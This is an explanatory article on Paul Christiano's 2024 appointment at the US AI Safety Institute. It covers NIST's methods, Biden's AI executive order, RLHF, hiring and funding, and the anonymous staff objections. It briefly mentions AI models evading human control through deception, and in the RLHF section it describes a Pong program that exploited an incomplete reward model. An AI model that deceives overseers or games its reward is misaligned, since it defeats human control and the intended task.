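# Paul Christiano's 2024 appointment as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute

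## The standards agency, the new institute and the researcher

In April 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, named the computer scientist Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced AI models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and had founded a nonprofit to continue that work. A month earlier, the technology news site VentureBeat had reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the choice.

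Christiano's post was technical, and he did not run the institute. NIST's usual work helps explain why the post might matter so much to people at the agency.

### How NIST works

Congress founded the agency in 1901. According to NIST (2009), American industry was then suffering from a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. Much of NIST's work is still maintaining references that other people use to check their instruments. NIST's *What Is a National Measurement Institute?* gives mammography as an example. A mammography machine should expose the patient to only as much radiation as a usable image requires, and nearly 9,000 American facilities trace the dose back, through a chain of calibrations, to a NIST radiation laboratory in Gaithersburg, Maryland. NIST calls this traceability and counts it among its core competencies.

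NIST also helps write documentary standards, which are agreed procedures for technical tasks such as measuring the dose a cancer patient receives. Experts draft these standards, and a professional body usually approves and publishes them. NIST contributes expertise to more than 1,500 such efforts.

NIST has no power to make anyone follow its guidance. Elham Tabassi, who led its programme on trustworthy AI, made this central to her evidence to Congress in October 2023. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, she described NIST as a "non-regulatory agency" that depends on companies, academics, nonprofits and other parts of government to help develop its guidance. She said this openness also leads people to use the guidance, because they trust a document they had a chance to shape.

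The AI Risk Management Framework is a full example of this method. Congress ordered it in a 2020 law. NIST published a request for information on 29 July 2021 and summarised the replies for a workshop that October. It released a concept paper for comment in December 2021, then a first draft, which it took to a workshop in March 2022, and a second draft, which was followed by another workshop in October 2022. Version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023, 18 months after the request for information, according to the timeline in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). By NIST's count, experts from more than 240 organisations took part.

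What came out of it is a procedure for handling risk, with no pass mark. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's general arrangements for managing AI risk, and applies at every stage. The other three, "map", "measure" and "manage", can be applied to a particular system at a particular point in its life. The document also describes what a trustworthy system looks like: among other things it is reliable, safe, secure, explainable and fair, with harmful bias managed. Use is voluntary. (NIST is now revising the framework, after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.)

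Voluntary guidance can become mandatory if another body requires its use. Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023) reported that in May 2023 Lynne Parker, a former deputy director of the White House science office, urged senators to require federal agencies to use the framework. In the same article, Tabassi described NIST's guidance as a basis for policymaking but said the agency itself does not make rules.

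NIST has tested what would now count as AI since the 1960s, when it began evaluating automated fingerprint identification. It later took on face, iris and speaker recognition. Its Text Retrieval Conference produced shared collections of documents on which researchers could compare search methods. A 2010 study estimated that without the conference, American internet users would have spent about 3.5 billion more hours on search engines between 1999 and 2009.

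A face-recognition study from December 2019 illustrates how NIST typically works. NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The team knew who was in each photograph, so it could count false positives, where the software matched photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it failed to match two photographs of the same person. In one-to-one matching, the kind that unlocks a phone, many algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Patrick Grother, the lead author, declined to say why because the study had not looked into causes.

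NIST took a similarly consultative approach to generative AI, which produces text and images. In June 2023 it set up a public working group of volunteers, which attracted about 1,000 participants. One of the group's four subjects was how to check such models before their release, a question the institute would later take on. The volunteers were to draft guidance on it together.

### The executive order and the institute

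On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Two days later Raimondo announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day (Sandle and Shepardson, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, Reuters, 2023).

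Britain announced its own institute at the same summit. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that until then only the companies that made new models had been testing them for safety. TIME quoted him as saying that the two institutes would give governments the means to test models themselves.

The founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), gave the institute the job of leading the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which outside researchers could test systems. Most of this work would have been familiar to NIST staff, but evaluating frontier models was new, although the agency had plenty of experience testing developers' software.

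Biden's order gave NIST a good deal to do and little time. Within 270 days, or by late July 2024, it had to:

- write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, and another to its existing guidance on secure software;
- start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
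- set out procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws;
- help make testing environments available, together with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

The original framework had taken twice as long by itself.

The red-teaming guidance was aimed especially at what the order called dual-use foundation models: large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: a model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, or evade human control through deception. The last is a standard worry among alignment researchers, but it had not been a standard subject for a measurement laboratory.

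Companies developing these models had to report to the government how the models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the Commerce Department set the technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data. NIST still had no regulatory powers, but its guidance would determine the content of a compulsory report, a larger role than the framework had given it. That role ended when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

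Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat in March 2024 that Biden's order specifically asked NIST and the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. The order's text only partly supports his account of NIST's role. It gave the main study of how AI might help people make CBRN weapons to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models produce nuclear, biological or chemical hazards, and the Defense Department to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study biological risks.

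NIST's assignment under the CBRN heading was narrower. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen. NIST was to work with industry on specifications for screening orders, good practice for managing databases of worrying sequences, and ways to check that the screening works. This work, together with the biosecurity benchmarks and the red-teaming guidance, plainly gave NIST a stake in the subject, above all on the biological side, but several other agencies also had one and NIST was not the leading agency.

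On 7 February 2024, Raimondo named the institute's first two leaders, neither of whom had come from an AI company. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had been special assistant to the president for economic policy at the White House. An administration official told TIME that she had worked on the executive order from the beginning. Earlier in her career, she had served in the Obama administration and worked in banking. Tabassi, a scientist who knew NIST's way of working well, became chief technology officer and would lead the institute's technical programmes. Kelly said that her first priority would be the tasks that the order had assigned to NIST.

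### Christiano before 2024

Christiano had spent most of his career working on how to control AI systems more capable than those that existed at the time. He earned a degree in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was in the theory group. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. His team worked on language models, the technology behind chatbots.

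He is best known for helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it with points, so somebody must first write a formula for what earns them, and a slightly wrong formula can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's choices. The program starts by acting more or less at random in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give points to each moment of behaviour, so that the preferred clips get higher totals. If two clips have predicted totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model estimates the chance that a person prefers the first as $e^{R_1}/(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$,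 so equal totals mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73%. The program trains to earn as many of these predicted points as it can. A person then compares some clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

The results were good for the time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a movement with no obvious formula, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour to make. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and in Qbert the program never got past the first level with human feedback.

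When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the game's goal, and the program had become very good at that part. Alignment researchers worry that far more capable systems could fail in the same way.

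Commerce later credited Christiano with "pioneering" work on RLHF. That is fair if it does not suggest that he invented learning from human preferences. The 2017 paper cites a long line of earlier experiments, and its contribution was to make the approach work on much harder tasks with relatively little human feedback. It was also a joint effort, and DeepMind (2017) listed three of its own researchers and three from OpenAI. Christiano led the research, according to *Paul Christiano*, a short biography by METR, the testing organisation that grew out of his nonprofit. AI companies later used the same cycle to train chatbots, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips.

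After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on how to align future AI systems with human interests. ARC also started ARC Evals to test companies' frontier models as an outside party. The project later became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Christiano served as technical adviser and board member. Of all his work, this testing was closest to the institute's new task, and few people had comparable experience in early 2024. By then he also sat on the trust that helps choose the board of the AI company Anthropic.

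The U.S. Department of Commerce announced his appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The release's biography of him covers his degrees and his work at OpenAI, at ARC and on testing frontier models, but mentions no earlier job in government or in a standards body. Most of the others appointed with him had served in government, according to the release.

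### Effective altruism and longtermism

According to VentureBeat's sources, NIST employees were troubled by Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members give to global health charities or work to reduce the suffering of farm animals, while others give priority to preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. Longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill did much to popularise, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its adherents reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Human extinction would also prevent all of those future lives, so they believe that even a small chance of it justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it.

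Effective altruism and longtermism often go together, but an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets need not be a longtermist. A person can also worry about an AI catastrophe without accepting either doctrine, since a large enough catastrophe would kill people who are alive now.

By early 2024, the label "effective altruist" could do some harm to a person's reputation in Washington. The movement's most famous adherent was Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Critics also complained that the movement's concern with extinction drew attention away from harms that people could already measure, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary security failures. NIST's AI staff had spent their time on similar subjects.

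VentureBeat wrote that Christiano was "known for his ties" to both schools but did not say what the ties were. This is thin evidence because it shows only how a reporter, and perhaps the reporter's sources, saw him, not whether he was a member, a friend or just someone with similar worries.

Christiano had built his career around the dangers of advanced AI and had published his own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. When the OpenAI Foundation later appointed him to its board, it described him as someone who "takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks" and thinks that developers must prepare before their systems become more dangerous. Plenty of effective altruists would agree with these views, as would many AI researchers with no ties to the movement.

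## How the institute recruited, November 2023 to March 2024

The institute needed people who could test frontier models, and there were few of them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this work happened inside the companies that built them. Anyone with direct experience was therefore likely to come from an AI company or one of the few outside testers, such as ARC Evals.

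NIST also had to find these people quickly. When Raimondo named Kelly director on 7 February 2024, the order's July deadline was 170 days away. The average federal hire took 101.2 days in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. At that pace, if NIST had begun a search the day Kelly was named, the new hire would have started in mid-May, about ten weeks before the deadline.

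### Hiring rules

According to the order's text in the Federal Register, agencies across the government had to use every appropriate authority to hire AI staff "rapidly". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring rules, had 60 days to review whether agencies needed "direct-hire authority" for AI jobs, and to grant it where appropriate. This authority lets an agency skip parts of the normal competition when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. OPM also had to consider allowing more appointments outside the competitive system, organise a shared recruitment for several agencies within 90 days, and issue guidance on pay incentives within 120 days.

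In December 2023, OPM granted direct-hire authority for IT specialists, computer scientists and engineers, and management and program analysts (OPM, 2024). Agencies across the government hired more than 250 AI practitioners in the first year of the recruitment drive.

NIST probably needed OPM's new direct-hire authority less than most agencies did, because it already had its own. It has run a separate personnel system since 1987, first as an experiment and then permanently, with broad pay bands and more freedom for managers to set salaries. In 2012 it gained permanent direct-hire authority for most scientific and engineering posts in the top three of its five bands, according to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012). A notice in the Federal Register (2019) extended this to the remaining scientific posts in those bands, including IT management. So by 2023 NIST could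 already hire a senior computer scientist directly. OPM's authority would have helped more with other posts, such as program analysts.

Direct hire removes the formal comparison of candidates but keeps much of the rest of the process. The table is based on the guide for applicants that NIST published in January 2026 and on the 2012 rules on public notice.

| Step | Ordinary competitive hire | Direct hire |
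|---|---|---|
| Advertising the job | Public notice | Public notice |
| Checking minimum qualifications | Required | Required |
| Tests and other set assessments | Required | Required |
| Rating and ranking applicants | Yes | No |
| Legal preference for military veterans | Applies | Does not apply |
| Sending names to the hiring manager | Depends on ratings and veterans' preference | Any qualified applicant may go forward |

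NIST posts its direct-hire notices on USAJOBS, the government's jobs website. The notices don't name candidates, so staff could know about a vacancy without knowing who was about to fill it. One of VentureBeat's anonymous sources claimed that Christiano's hiring was rushed and that nobody had known about it until that day. Even a direct hire that followed every rule could have looked that way to people inside the agency.

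The applicant ranking that direct hire skips was often not very rigorous. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of competitive job announcements open to the public relied entirely on a self-assessment questionnaire and a CV review by human-resources staff. This process seems unlikely to identify someone who could tell whether a model would help a person make a biological weapon.

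Direct hire would not have removed the whole delay either. In the Federation of American Scientists' figures, 55 of the 101 days passed between a manager's request to hire and the candidate's acceptance of an offer. The other 46 passed between acceptance and the first day at work, and skipping the ranking of applicants does not shorten that period. The order asked OPM to look for ways to speed up the vetting of new staff. In the 2024 fiscal year, 26% of federal hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities open to them, so some may not have used the quicker routes at all.

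No public record shows which hiring authority NIST used for Christiano. The Commerce Department's announcement does not name one, and VentureBeat described the post only as "non-political". Direct hire would suit a senior computer scientist. So might a temporary appointment in the excepted service, which is outside the usual competitive hiring rules. The order had also encouraged agencies to use such appointments. NIST could not have used both, because direct hire does not cover excepted-service posts, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. Direct hire would have required NIST to advertise the post first, so without knowing the authority, an outsider cannot tell whether the agency skipped a legally required step.

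Hiring quickly is, by itself, poor evidence that something went wrong. According to VentureBeat, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists wrote on X that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon" and that the order's timelines required one. He was right about the timelines, but that doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, because an agency can hire quickly and still tell its staff what it is doing.

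### Pay

NIST had much less freedom over pay than over hiring procedure. In 2024, its top pay band for scientists and engineers in the Washington area ran from $163,964 to $191,900 (NIST, 2024). Division chiefs outside the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top career managers, had the same ceiling. NIST's personnel system lets managers offer some recruits a higher starting salary or a recruitment allowance, but these options were meant to help it compete with universities and ordinary employers as much as with AI companies.

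Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, has warned that the government is short of AI experts and lamented that many of them go to private labs for much higher pay, according to Lawfare. A researcher who left one of those labs for the institute probably took a large pay cut. Christiano had not worked at an AI company since 2021, so lab salaries are an imperfect guide to how much income he gave up.

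Pay may also have affected who applied. People who knew how to test frontier models and could earn far more elsewhere needed another reason to want the job, and worry about where those models were heading was an obvious one. If so, the institute was always likely to attract candidates with strong views about the dangers of AI, whether or not they were connected to effective altruism.

### Money and buildings

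Congress provided the institute's initial funding in its spending bill for the 2024 fiscal year. Senators welcomed the money on 7 March 2024, five months into that fiscal year. The Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gave the amount as $10 million, but Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gave it as "up to $10 million". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called this a down payment. At NIST's top salary, $10 million would pay about 50 people for a year, with nothing left for their benefits or for computers.

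Britain had put an initial £100 million, or roughly $125 million, into the taskforce that became its institute. The government also promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The £100 million was not an annual budget, so the comparison with US funding is rough, but the gap was very large either way.

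The British institute had other early advantages. It inherited the taskforce's research team, which had been growing since the spring of 2023, and had priority access to the government's new computing resources. Leading AI companies had already promised the taskforce early access to their models. The American institute started with a director, a chief technology officer and any help NIST could spare.

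Some of the help came from industry. Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources and Microsoft was offering engineering teams, according to The Daily BS's *Biden Tech Agency Grapples With Lab Flooding and Funding Woes* (2024), a news-service summary of a Washington Post report. Amazon's contribution was worth half the most Congress would provide. Some people in the AI field worried that such gifts would give large technology companies too much influence over the agency, a reasonable worry because its job was to test products from such companies.

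NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that a reduced budget for that fiscal year had forced the agency to freeze hiring, take fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's work on AI but feared that its new duties would draw attention away from its core programmes. VentureBeat's sources did not mention money, and Locascio's testimony does not establish that the freeze had begun by early March, but scientists whose own groups could not hire might have resented a prominent outside appointment.

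The institute got more help in July 2024, when the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal program for improving government technology, awarded a combined $13.8 million to the Commerce and Energy departments. Part of the money was for the institute, according to *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (Nihill and Alder, 2024).

A National Academies study published in early 2023 found that roughly two-thirds of NIST's facilities in Maryland and Colorado failed to meet acceptable standards (Physics World, *From national treasure to failing facilities*). Leaks and floods had destroyed an electron microscope used in semiconductor research and forced NIST to abandon a basement laboratory for quantum computing. Scientists were patching their laboratories with duct tape and cardboard, and the study estimated that technical staff were losing 10%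 to 40% of their productivity to faults and do-it-yourself repairs (Nextgov, *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says*, 2023). The study endorsed a plan to more than triple the construction and maintenance budget for over a decade (Thomas, *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities*, 2023).

The Washington Post returned to the subject on 6 March 2024. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of the article, more than a dozen current and former employees, administration officials and others described black mould, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet and floods at NIST. Kent Rochford, a former acting director, remembered buckets under a leaking roof, though he had left in 2018. A Commerce Department spokesman replied that NIST was carrying out its duties under the order effectively, but accepted that AI would need more money in the long term, according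 to The Daily BS.

These problems mattered less to the institute than to a laboratory that measures tiny vibrations or needs steady humidity. Testing a language model mostly requires computing power, skilled people and access to the model, although blackouts and a poor internet connection would disrupt it. But Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said at the May hearing that the decay was damaging staff morale and putting some employees in real danger, Taylor reported.

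### The planned grant to RAND

Members of Congress had complained about the institute's lack of openness well before anyone reported on Christiano. On 14 December 2023, Lucas and Lofgren wrote to Locascio about how the institute planned to fund outside research. Four subcommittee leaders also signed, so the signatories were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

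The lawmakers asked for details of the institute's funding methods and oversight, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they also criticised NIST for planning research grants without announcing a competition, and doubted the quality of AI safety research from outside groups, which they said routinely "hide behind secrecy". Politico connected the letter to a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation best known for its work on defence, and described RAND as having ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. NIST does not seem to have settled the matter quickly, since VentureBeat was still calling the RAND grant "potential" in March 2024.

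The letter is much firmer evidence than the later reports of staff anger, because six named members of both parties put their complaints in writing. It also makes those reports somewhat easier to believe, because it shows that people who knew NIST well were already worried, nearly three months before VentureBeat's article, that its new institute was choosing partners without an open process. But the letter concerned research grants, which are awarded under different rules from those for hiring, so it is not evidence that NIST broke any rule when it recruited Christiano.

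Its signers were not trying to stop the institute either. On 22 February 2024, ten weeks after the December letter, two of them, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, led a request to the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to establish the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Lofgren, who had also signed the letter, joined the request.

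## The staff objections reported in March 2024

VentureBeat published its article on 7 March 2024, 40 days before the Commerce Department confirmed that Christiano had the job. It reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. According to the article, the agency had allegedly rushed him through hiring without anyone knowing, and the choice had come directly from Raimondo. VentureBeat also reported that employees feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity".

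The article's account of the mood inside NIST seems to come entirely from people who asked not to be named. VentureBeat attributed its report of the threats to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation" and its report of the rushed hiring to one of them. It gave no separate attribution for its claims about Raimondo's role or the employees' fears, which presumably came from the same people. It quoted none of them directly, so words such as "crisis" and "outrage" may be the reporter's own. The article did not say how many employees objected or which part of NIST they worked in. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied to VentureBeat's questions when it was published.

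Readers sympathetic to effective altruism soon questioned this sourcing online. Some argued that the sources probably didn't work at NIST, because VentureBeat would have said so if they did. Others answered that an employee afraid of being identified might ask a reporter to leave that out. Either view could be right, since a Commerce official or a congressional aide could also have had direct knowledge. One reader thought the story was more likely than not broadly true, but said it would be misleading if only one or two people had threatened to leave.

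A month earlier, VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* had covered complaints about the institute's lack of openness and mentioned the outlet's own reporting on a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI security. This coverage made VentureBeat an obvious place for an unhappy employee to take a story, and it gave the outlet an existing pattern to fit the story into.

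VentureBeat's article seems to have changed after publication. A copy on a blog, Kowatek's *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*, has the same claims about NIST staff but lacks remarks by Kaushik, the only named person VentureBeat interviewed, that Christiano was "extremely qualified" and that fast hiring was welcome. The copy is probably an early version, in which case the first readers saw Kaushik sympathise with the scientists but not defend the candidate.

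The following week, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024), an opinion piece hostile to effective altruism, presented the allegations as fact. It said that a "mutiny" was brewing at NIST and that Raimondo was responsible for fast-tracking Christiano. It credited VentureBeat for the mutiny claim and gave no new source for either claim. It also said that Christiano's forecasts of an AI catastrophe had contributed to the controversy, although VentureBeat's article had not mentioned them. Readers of both pieces might have thought that two outlets had confirmed the story, but it still relied on one set of anonymous sources.

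### The threats to resign

VentureBeat's wording about threats to resign could mean that a scientist told a manager they would leave if Christiano arrived, or that somebody said so casually to colleagues. A letter to NIST's leadership would be good evidence of the more serious kind of threat, as would an account from a manager who had received one or from a scientist who left and gave the appointment as the reason.

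As of December 2026, no NIST employee appears to have objected to the appointment publicly under their own name, or to have said that they resigned over it.

The threats may still have been real. People often threaten to leave and then stay, and scientists who do leave a government laboratory don't usually explain themselves to the press. Some may have changed their minds after meeting Christiano. But if several well-known scientists had left together in the spring of 2024, reporters would very likely have noticed, because they and Congress were already watching the institute. It is fairly plausible that some people at NIST were angry enough to talk of leaving. The "revolt" in the article's headline is less plausible, at least if it means an organised protest or a large number of people.

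At least two people prominent in NIST's work on AI have left since then. One was Tabassi, the institute's first chief technology officer, who had spent more than 25 years in the civil service. Brookings (2025), a policy research organisation in Washington, announced on 30 January 2025 that she would direct its work on AI and emerging technology. This was nine months after Christiano's appointment and ten days after Trump returned to office. No public information connects her move with Christiano.

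The other was Reva Schwartz, who had led NIST's work on AI risk management and later co-founded Civitaas, a company that studies the effects of AI in real use. In an interview, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), she criticised how most people in the field test AI, but she did not mention Christiano or say why she had left.

Departures after January 2025 are poor evidence because NIST was shrinking for other reasons. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, including 89 at a laboratory that tests the government's encryption.

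### The rushed hire and Raimondo's role

The claim that nobody knew about the hire until the day of the article cannot be literally true, since somebody had to process the hire. The source probably meant that the scientists who would work near Christiano had not heard about it, which is plausible.

It is unclear whether NIST rushed, because there is no public record of when it advertised the post, when Christiano applied, whom else it considered or when it made an offer. The little that is known fits an ordinary hire about as well as a hurried one. At the average federal pace, a search that began in mid-January 2024 would have ended in an accepted offer around 7 March, and the new hire would have started work about six and a half weeks later. Commerce announced the appointment 40 days after the article. These are averages, and Christiano may not have started on the day of the announcement.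 Still, a process of normal length could have looked sudden to someone who learned of it near the end.

The claim about Raimondo has the weakest attribution of the four. VentureBeat wrote that the appointment "was said to come directly from" her but did not identify the source. The U.S. Department of Commerce later announced that Raimondo had "named" Christiano, but it used the same word for the institute's other new leaders, and she had also announced Kelly and Tabassi in February. The wording does not confirm that she chose him herself, since a cabinet secretary can announce an appointment that somebody else has made.

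Kaushik told VentureBeat that he hoped Raimondo would reconsider "her choice" if it drove top scientists away. This doesn't independently confirm that Raimondo chose Christiano either, because Kaushik may have accepted the reporter's account. Records of the selection or a statement from Raimondo, Kelly or NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, would be much better evidence, but none seems to have been published.

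The scientists would have had a serious grievance if Raimondo had settled on Christiano for a non-political post before NIST considered anyone else, because any advertisement for the job would then have been a formality. Their grievance would have been much smaller if she suggested his name to people who were free to reject it, or approved Kelly's choice.

### Complaints about procedure

The coverage mixed complaints about procedure, Christiano's beliefs and scientific method. A person could make any one of these complaints without the others, and resolving one would not have resolved the rest.

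The procedural complaint is that NIST filled an important post quickly and secretly, perhaps on a politician's instructions. The complaint would be just as strong if NIST had hired a popular veteran metrologist this way. NIST could have answered much of it in a page by telling staff when it advertised the post, which hiring authority it used and who made the selection. If the answers were bad, the remedy would have been to rerun the search openly, and Christiano could have applied again and might well have been chosen.

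### Complaints about belief

The fear that effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity is a complaint about Christiano himself. The VentureBeat article gives no example of a decision that staff expected him to slant. Its harshest description of the movement is that "many say" it is a "cult-like group" of the wealthy and influential, and VentureBeat does not attribute this view to anyone at NIST.

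The worry behind the objections is reasonable, because whoever designs the institute's tests also decides, in effect, what it will not test. A person who believes that AI may soon cause a catastrophe might spend a small budget looking for signs of one, and might read an ambiguous result as a warning. But someone who thinks the danger is fanciful could make the opposite mistakes, and nobody would suggest barring them from the job. A scientist's ties to effective altruists are also very weak evidence of whether they will report a result honestly.

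The usual protections against this sort of bias work regardless of what the scientist believes. The institute could publish its reasons for choosing its tests and have outsiders review the results. If Christiano had a financial or institutional interest in a company being tested, he could recuse himself from that work. Rejecting him for his associations would have been a much cruder remedy, and the institute would have lost his experience.

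Part of this complaint was about priorities, and people had been making it before VentureBeat's sources did. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes the workshop that NIST held in November 2023 to start planning the institute. One of the working groups proposed there was on society and technology. Serena Oduro, of the research group Data & Society, asked that every group's work include concerns such as bias and discrimination. By her account, NIST never took this up, and the society and technology group became a group on safety and security.

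Oduro was not a NIST employee, and she does not blame Christiano. Her account suggests the institute was already moving away from the harms she cared about months before anyone reported his name. A different head of AI safety would still have had to carry out Biden's order, so a critic who wanted the institute to spend more time on discrimination would have needed to change its instructions.

### Complaints about method, and Kaushik's comments

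The objection about method, probably the strongest, was that nobody yet knew how to measure the dangers in question to NIST's usual standard. It came from Kaushik, who knew science policy well but did not work at NIST. As far as the article shows, the anonymous sources did not raise it.

He told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded". He said an evaluation programme for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was uncharted territory. He could understand the apprehension that NIST scientists "would be having", which sounds more like an inference than a report of what they had told him. He hoped the institute would employ the best measurement scientists and build on NIST's strengths instead of remaking its mission, and he thought Commerce's leadership was responsible for ensuring that appointments stayed "true to science".

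Members of Congress had made a similar point in their December letter about the institute's research grants. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body*, they complained that organisations in the field often produced research that others could not reproduce, and used evaluation methods that "lack construct validity". A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A virology quiz might lack it if high scores did not mean that a model could help someone in a laboratory.

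Schwartz raised a related objection from within NIST's own tradition in her interview *Beyond the Benchmark*. She argued that the most challenging risks come less from what AI tools can do than from how people choose to use them. In her view, most evaluations feed a model prepared prompts and score the answers, so they miss whether people then check an answer, ignore it or act on it without thinking. She was speaking about the whole field two years later, so her remarks are not evidence of what she or her colleagues thought of Christiano in 2024. But they help explain why someone who had worked on NIST's risk framework might have been uneasy about an institute built largely around capability tests.

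Better tests and honest statements of how uncertain their results are would address a complaint of this kind. Appointing someone else would not have helped much, because the order required NIST to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities in any case, and someone with less experience testing frontier models might have found that harder.

Kaushik was concerned about whether the new work would respect NIST's methods and whether the agency would lose staff over the appointment. He did not object to the speed of the hire or to Christiano's qualifications. He said it would be a shame if certain appointments caused NIST's "superstar scientists" to quit, and that in that case he would hope Raimondo would weigh what she stood to lose "by appointing one person" and reconsider.

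Kaushik's last remark was conditional, and the condition does not appear to have been met. The remark is also debatable as a rule, and Kaushik did not say how many resignations would have been too many. An agency that drops a candidate whenever its best scientists threaten to leave gives them a veto, which is easier to defend if they object to weak science than if they object to a colleague's philosophy. But NIST would have found it very hard to replace a group of leading measurement scientists, and the institute needed their help.

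Money may also have caused resentment, as at least one online commenter suspected. Locascio told Congress in May 2024 that, besides freezing hiring, NIST had paused work on new standards for electric vehicles and on new capacity for clinical and biological standards, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). Meanwhile, NIST was spending $6 million on the institute. But nobody at NIST is on record connecting the cuts with the objections to Christiano.

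### The official response

Neither NIST nor Commerce seems to have answered the staff complaints directly. VentureBeat said it would update its article if Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano replied. It apparently did revise the article, but it added no reply from any of them.

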